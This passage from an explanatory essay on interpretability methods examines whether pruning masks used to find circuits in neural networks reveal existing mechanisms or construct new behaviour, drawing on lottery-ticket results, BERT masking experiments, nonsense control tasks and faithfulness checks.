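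The mask does nearly as well with a fixed random classification layer, which assigns vowels to directions in the model's output arbitrarily, so the mask has to learn the assignment. The mask also reaches 74.3% on a model with random weights, well above the full trained model's score. The paper stresses that masks do better on trained models than on random ones, usually by about 10 points and by up to 25, and concludes that the circuits reflect computation learned in pretraining. The gap supports that conclusion, but the random model's score shows that a mask can get much of the accuracy without any pretrained computation.

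A mask that keeps 3.1% of the weights can hold about 200,000 bits for every million weights. Yet its test accuracy is only two points below its training accuracy, so the accuracy doesn't come mainly from memorising recordings. The main results don't include the accuracy of each circuit's complement, so they don't show whether these circuits are complete.

### What a better curve says about capacity

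For a fixed set of units, if one curve reaches the same divergence as another with fewer units, its mask has less capacity at that divergence. But on the 30-template task, even Edge Pruning's smaller circuit can hold 15 bits for each of its 200 training prompts, and storing which of two names is correct takes only one bit.

A more effective search may find smaller circuits because it follows the training data more closely, so a better curve doesn't show that the mask uses less of its capacity to record the training prompts. It would help to plot both training and held-out scores at each size, since a widening gap between them would show the size at which overfitting begins to matter.

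Making a circuit more complete can also increase its mask's capacity while reducing arbitrary choice. Suppose a 1,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small keeps one edge from each of 50 redundant pairs, and the random seed determines which. Adding the other 50 edges raises the mask's capacity by about 250 bits but removes 50 bits of arbitrary choice. The larger mask scores no better on the curve, but it depends less on the seed and describes the model more fully.

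Circuits at the same point on the curve can follow different rules. Each training prompt in the February 2026 replication has one male and one female name, so a circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Of 100 masks, 77 reached the target loss, but when both characters had the same gender, many of their circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability. The full model got 81% of those prompts right. According to the replication, improving only the trade-off between loss and circuit size can produce appealing but misleading explanations.

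## Can a small mask produce behaviour the model did not have?

A network with random weights has no mechanism for a mask to locate. If training a mask makes such a network classify photographs, the ability must come from which weights the mask keeps, because the weights were set without using the photographs. Researchers have trained such masks since 2019, and these masks are the clearest cases of a mask assembling a rule. Unlike a random network, a trained model already contains useful features, but these can make a new rule easier to assemble.

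### Masks over untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across these masks while studying the lottery ticket hypothesis in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). Frankle and Carbin had proposed that a large random network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. Frankle and Carbin found these subnetworks by iterative magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and resets the rest to their initial values before training again. Zhou and colleagues left out the retraining. They expected the pruned network to do no better than chance, which is 10% for handwritten digits, but its accuracy was nearly 40%.

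They explain this by treating pruning as a form of training. Training was already moving many of the weights that end up small towards zero, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction.

Next they froze the random weights and trained the mask directly. Each weight had a learned probability of staying in the network, and the loss had no penalty on size. The table gives test accuracy.

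| Task | Mask taken from a trained network | Trained mask | Trained mask, rescaled weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

(The first column uses an improved pruning rule that also favours weights whose sign stayed the same. Rescaling multiplies the kept weights in a layer by the total number of weights divided by the number kept, so a layer that keeps a quarter of its weights has them multiplied by four.)

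Zhou and colleagues point out that the finished network can be stored as a random seed and a mask, because the seed is enough to regenerate the original weights. Everything the network has learned about digits is in the mask. The masks removed 7 to 89% of the weights, so not all of them were small.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The researchers learned a score for each weight and kept the highest-scoring share in each layer. Their largest network, a Wide ResNet-50, had 69 million weights, with random signs and the same magnitude within each layer. The mask kept 30% of them, or 20.6 million, and the resulting network reached 73.3% accuracy. A ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, reaches the same accuracy after ordinary training. Training all the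 weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%.

A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can hold about 61 million bits, according to the capacity formula. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the number of possible masks mattered, and they note that this number is largest when the mask keeps half the weights. They tried keeping 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the weights on the small photographs, and accuracy was best between 30 and 70%.

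That result alone can't separate the effect of the number of possible masks from that of the number of weights kept, since both change together. Another experiment in the paper separates them by widening the random network while keeping the same number of weights, and accuracy still rose. An L0 penalty would be identical for all of these masks, but their capacity grows with the width of the network. Wider networks may have other advantages too, but the result is what one would expect if the choice of weights produces the gain in accuracy.

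### Building a weight out of random ones

Ramanujan and colleagues argued that a wide enough random network must contain a good subnetwork by chance. Later proofs rely far less on chance, because several random weights can add up to one useful weight.

Suppose a trained network multiplies a signal by 0.34. A random network has five parallel connections with weights 0.83, −0.62, 0.45, −0.27 and 0.14, and their outputs add up. A mask that keeps some of these connections multiplies the signal by the sum of the kept weights.

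| Target weight | Closest single weight | Error | Closest sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.83 − 0.62 + 0.14 = 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.45 − 0.27 = 0.18 | 0.01 |
| −0.45 | −0.62 | 0.17 | −0.62 + 0.45 − 0.27 = −0.44 | 0.01 |

A mask over five weights can produce 32 possible sums, and each extra weight doubles that number. The number of random weights needed to approximate a target therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Coming within 0.001 of the target instead of 0.01 takes about ten times as many weights if the mask can keep only one, but only a few more if it can keep any subset.

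Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, used this idea to prove a theorem about whole networks. Take any target network with d neurons per layer and l layers, whose weight matrices never lengthen a signal. A random network that is twice as deep, and wider by a factor proportional to log(dl/ε), almost certainly contains a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's on every input of length 1 or less. The same random network works for every target of that shape, so changing the mask is enough to switch between any two of them. (Neurons in these networks output only positive values, so the proof uses one set of connections for positive inputs and another for negative ones.)

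They also tried the method on a digit classifier with 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. For each weight, a solver chose which of about 21 random numbers to sum. The resulting network used 3.7 million of these numbers, about nine per original weight, and had the same accuracy. This took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Finding these sums has since become much faster when weights can take only a limited set of values. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) reports solving enough of these problems for a network of 25 million 8-bit weights in about 33 minutes on one CPU.

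In both experiments, the solver was given the values it had to match. Someone training a circuit mask has only prompts and a loss, and no one has proved that training can reliably find the masks that exist according to these theorems. Pensia and colleagues note that finding them is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance. The experiments on photographs suggest that gradient descent often finds good masks anyway.

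### How sparse such a mask can be

The result of nine numbers per weight may not apply to circuits, which keep only a tiny share of a model's units. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the logarithmic theorem gives no useful guarantee of sparsity. To match every target, its masks have to keep a constant share of the random network's weights, however large the network is.

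A mask can be much sparser if the random network is larger. To come within 0.01 of every target between −1 and 1, the possible masks must produce at least 100 different sums, because each sum covers an interval 0.02 wide. The next table shows how many random weights provide that many sums.

| Weights kept | Random weights needed | Possible sums | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6.6 |
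| 2 | 15 | 105 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 120 | 6.9 |
| Any number | 7 | 128 | 7.0 |

(Real sums overlap and cluster, so a random network needs somewhat more weights than this.)

The capacity hardly changes from row to row, even though k does. A mask that keeps one weight out of 100 can encode about as much as a mask that keeps three out of 10, with a third of the L0 penalty.

Natale and colleagues prove a general version. If a mask must keep exactly k of n random weights, where k is at most half of n, it has a fair chance of coming within ε of a given target when

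n·H(k/n) ≥ c·log₂(k/ε),

where H is the binary entropy and c is a constant. The left side is the usual approximation to the capacity of a mask that keeps k of n units. The right side grows with the number of bits needed to state the target to the required precision. Hitting every target with high probability requires an extra logarithmic factor.

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound by counting masks. If a random network must be able to imitate any d × d matrix of weights up to a certain size, there must be at least as many masks as clearly different matrices. That requires a capacity of at least ½·log₂(k/ε) bits per weight in the matrix. With k = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 8.3 bits.

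In a random network, the mask's capacity determines what behaviour it can create, and k matters because it affects that capacity. Limiting k does not rule out a new behaviour if there are enough units to choose from.

These theorems concern masks over single weights. Circuit finders usually gate heads, neurons or edges, each of which involves many weights that the mask can't adjust separately. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) covers masks that remove whole structures from convolutional image networks. As its title indicates, the random network is larger by a polynomial factor instead of a logarithmic one. Nobody has shown that masking a language model's 32,000 edges gives freedom comparable to masking millions of random weights.

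### BERT with its weights reset

Cao and colleagues tested how much a coarser mask, with one gate per neuron, can do in a language model. They trained masks on three versions of BERT: the trained model, one with everything except the trained word vectors randomly reset, and one with everything randomly reset. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, labelling grammatical dependencies, and finding names of people, places and organisations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the weights of each version. Scores are out of 100.

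| Task | Method | Trained model | Only word vectors kept | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Dependencies | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the mask scores only 6 points higher on the trained model than on the version with reset layers, probably because the new output layer can learn much of this task from word vectors alone. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a mask has found anything in BERT's layers.

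Dependencies link words to other words in the sentence, so word vectors alone don't predict them well. Here the gap is 33 points. Fine-tuning the model with reset layers scores 79.1, so the training data are enough to learn much of the task from that starting point. The mask scores far lower, at 54.3, so choosing neurons is a poor substitute for changing weights in this case.

One likely reason is that the units are coarse, since each gate switches a whole neuron. DiscoGP's masks, which also gate single weights, did well on vowels even in a speech model with random weights. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results fit the theorems, in which finer units make new behaviour easier to create.

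When Cao and colleagues used only 72 gates for the whole model, accuracy remained high on both part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing. A mask of 72 on-or-off gates holds at most 72 bits, which leaves little room to store training sentences or encode a new parser. However, the accuracy also reflects whatever the output layer learned, and they tested these masks only on the trained model. Testing the same 72 gates on a reset model would separate the output layer's contribution from the trained model's.

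The locations of the kept weights are further evidence that the masks reflect something in the trained model. In BERT, the kept weights were concentrated in particular layers, lowest for parts of speech, higher for dependencies and highest for names. In the model with reset layers, they were spread evenly across layers. Random layers are statistically alike, so there is little advantage in keeping weights in one rather than another.

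### A stronger penalty on BERT

If an L0 penalty stopped masks from learning tasks on their own, a stronger penalty should lower the reset model's score more than the trained model's. We can check this with results from an appendix to the same paper. The table gives the score on the trained model minus the score on the version that kept only the word vectors.

| Penalty strength λ | Parts of speech | Dependencies | Names |
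|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 32.6 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| 25 | 4.4 | 28.7 | 14.4 |
| 125 | −1.2 | 20.8 | −6.9 |

The gap shrinks at every step on all three tasks. At λ = 125, tagging scores higher on the model with reset layers (86.1) than on the trained one (84.9). Cao and colleagues conclude that this setting forces too much sparsity.

The penalty seems to remove the model's contribution before it removes what the output layer can learn. In the reset model, most of the tagging score comes from the word vectors and the output layer, which the penalty doesn't apply to, so closing gates lowers the score only slightly. Closing gates in the trained model removes useful computation. A mask that uses the model's own output layer might respond differently, but these results are direct evidence that a smaller mask is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

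### A nonsense rule for "is" and "when"

Conmy and colleagues had less success training masks on transformers with scrambled weights, although they made some progress with zero ablation. The February 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work instead used a trained model and optimised the mask to produce behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

In its pronoun task, prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he" use ten common names, five male and five female. For the nonsense version, the author changed the correct next word to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit with about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the required word. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the required word had to be more probable than every other word, including the pronouns. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

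A mask could produce new behaviour by combining small side effects of many nodes. Suppose ten nodes respond to the gender of the name, and each raises the logit of "is" relative to "when" by 0.3 after a male name and does the reverse after a female name. In the full model, other nodes make the pronoun far more likely than either word, so these effects don't change the top prediction. If the mask removes the nodes that promote the pronoun and keeps these ten, their effects add up to a logit difference of 3, which gives the required word a 95% probability relative to the other. Some nodes would also have to keep the rest of the vocabulary unlikely. The final layer norm can help by amplifying weak signals.

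The model has already learned about gender, so the mask only has to connect an existing feature to new outputs. But with just ten names, the circuit could instead have memorised an answer for each, which takes only 10 bits. Testing it on names that weren't in the training prompts would distinguish these two explanations.

### Units that change their role

A mask can also change what the remaining units compute, since each unit's activation depends on the units that feed it. Suppose a node adds the outputs of two heads. The first writes +1 after a female name and −1 after a male one, and the second does the opposite. In the full model, the two outputs cancel, so the node always receives 0 and does not encode gender. If the mask removes the second head, the node becomes a gender detector, although its weights haven't changed.

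The replication found several nodes whose activations differ between the circuit and the full model:

- In a circuit for choosing "him" or "her", one node is negative on female names. In the full model, the same node is positive on male names.
- Another node in such a circuit reports the first character's gender at the end of the prompt and helps to choose the pronoun. In the full model, its activation there doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't be doing that job.
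- In a circuit for predicting question marks, one node is negative on questions and near zero on other sentences. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't reveal whether the sentence is a question.

In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name. A pronoun circuit kept none of the nodes that direct this attention, so its head averages over all the words equally. The circuit still works because the nodes it kept respond strongly to names and barely to anything else. If a name produces a signal of 6 and the other five words produce 0 each, the average is 1, which is weaker but still carries the gender.

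Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the model does not need to find the name. Leaving out that step makes the circuit smaller, which lowers the L0 penalty.

### Why a limit on bits does not prevent this

Memorising a larger training set takes more bits. Storing 150 random pronouns takes 150 bits and storing 300 takes 300, so a mask with a capacity of 200 bits can store the first set but not every version of the second. A rule, such as "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, takes the same number of bits however many prompts follow it.

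Such a rule also takes few bits to specify when the model already has the right feature. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion ways to assign one token to male names and another to female ones. Specifying one of these pairs takes 31 bits, so masks that could produce every pair would need at least that much capacity. The table shows how quickly a mask over GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges reaches 31 bits.

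| Edges kept | Capacity in bits | Enough to name any pair of tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | No |
| 2 | 29 | No |
| 3 | 42 | Yes |
| 67 | About 690 | Yes |

A capacity limit would have to allow at most two edges to guarantee that masks could not produce all of the nonsense pairs. Two edges are too few for the real he/she mechanism, which passes through several heads. Even then, masks could produce some of the pairs.

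As with memorising, having enough capacity doesn't guarantee that a suitable mask exists. Most pairs of tokens may be impossible to reach with three edges, or with 67. If so, the limit comes from the model's features and connections rather than the number of bits in the mask.

The replication's experiment with two names shows how little information can separate a faithful circuit from an unfaithful one. The prompts have the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the answer is "him". Many circuits that did well on the training prompts, which pair a male name with a female one, failed when both names had the same gender. This would happen if the circuits used the opposite of the second name's gender instead of the first name's gender. The full model is nearly as accurate on same-gender prompts as on the training prompts (81% against 89%), so it can't be relying on the second name.

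Choosing between the two rules takes one bit. Since the runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, the training set as a whole didn't determine that choice. Adding same-gender prompts would determine it, because the rule based on the second name gives the wrong answer on them. A tighter size limit would not, unless the correct rule needed fewer nodes.

### Comparing real tasks with control tasks

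The replication's author finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one. If the model has 10,000 nodes, a 10-node mask can hold 111 bits and a 30-node mask can hold 291. A limit between 10 and 30 nodes would have allowed the real circuit and ruled out the nonsense circuit that the search found.

That limit is hard to choose without running the nonsense task, though. A circuit of 30 nodes is not suspicious in itself, because some real mechanisms need far more, as the pronoun circuit probably would with mean ablation. The important comparison is between the circuit's size and the size needed for a task the model never learned.

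Probing researchers already make this comparison. Cao and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's proposal to test probes on control tasks, which keep the same inputs but replace the answers with arbitrary ones. Researchers can then subtract the control score from the real score. Suppose masks of three sizes gave these accuracies:

| Nodes kept | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
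| 5 | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| 30 | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

The 30-node masks score best on the real task, but their scores provide almost no information about the model, because masks of that size can learn the control task nearly as well. At 10 nodes, most of the accuracy above chance depends on something the model had learned. Researchers can use an L0 penalty to look for the mask size with the largest gap between real-task and control-task accuracy. The BERT results show that this size need not be the smallest.

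The control has to match the kind of failure researchers want to detect. Giving each name a random answer measures how much a mask can memorise. The "is" and "when" task measures how easily a mask can connect gender to new words. As a third control, researchers could reset the model's weights and keep the real answers, to measure how much of the task a mask can do without learned features.

Subtraction doesn't establish what any particular circuit does. A large difference is good evidence that the mask located a mechanism already in the model, but a small difference leaves the question open. A mask that could have assembled a rule may still have located the real mechanism, which might be easier for training to find.

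### Removing random or adversarial subsets

A mask can assemble a nonsense rule partly because training always removes the same units. In the example with two heads, the node detects gender only while the second head is absent. In response to the replication, one researcher proposed removing a different subset of the outside units each time, which would expose that dependence.

Suppose the circuit has a loss of 0.05 when the second head is off and 0.69 when it is on, because it can then only guess between two answers. If the head is on half the time, the average loss is 0.37, which misses a target of 0.15. A circuit that relies on removing 20 units, each on half the time, has almost no chance of meeting the target, because all 20 are off together in only about one draw in a million.

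Requiring a circuit to work under every subset is much stricter than requiring it to be small. One subset leaves every unit on, which gives the full model, so the circuit can't have a behaviour that the full model lacks on the same prompts. The nonsense circuit fails this requirement because the full model doesn't predict "is" and "when".

Random subsets test this only on average. If a circuit fails only when 20 particular outside units are all on, random draws will rarely reveal the failure. An adversarial search for the most damaging subset is more likely to find it. The researcher's team trained parameter decompositions, which split a model's weights into simpler components, first with random subsets and later with adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues cite one such method, stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025.

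An adversary that can choose a different subset for every prompt can also break a faithful circuit, by combining small, meaningless effects until they change the answer. The team therefore makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. The researcher also expects that varying the subsets removes the need to freeze the layer norms.

Even the adversarial test can't correct a badly chosen set of prompts. Suppose the full model relies mainly on the first name but also contains a weaker route that uses the second. On prompts with one male and one female name, both routes give the same answer. A circuit made of the second route could pass the test on these prompts no matter which other units are on, but it would fail on prompts where both names have the same gender.

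### Checking predictions against the full model

A circuit also implies how the full model should behave on prompts outside the circuit's training set, which researchers can test. Gao and colleagues did this with their circuit for closing lists in Python, where a flat list ends in one bracket and a nested list in two. If the circuit is right, the model detects each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

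This method should fail in two situations. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. A very long nested list should lower the average and look flat, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues tested the full model in both situations, and it made both mistakes.

The circuit predicts the full model's errors, which we would have no reason to expect if the mask had assembled the rule itself. This is better evidence that the mask located a rule already in the model than a low loss on the original task would be. However, the circuit was trimmed and rescaled by hand, and it was one of three chosen for their apparent simplicity. The pronoun circuits that rely on the second name fail the same kind of check, because they predict mistakes on same-gender prompts that the full model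 mostly doesn't make.

Such checks are harder to turn into a single score. The replication's author measured how much removing each node from the full model raised the loss, then counted how many of the 20 most important nodes each circuit contained. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost everything, and the author suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. In that case, a circuit could leave them out and still describe how the model chooses the pronoun.

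Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They think full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations inside the circuit as well as outside it. If a node carries only the name's gender, replacing its activation on a prompt about Sarah with its activation on a prompt about any other girl should leave the answer unchanged. A node that had changed its role would probably fail this test in the full model, where the units that the mask removed are still active.
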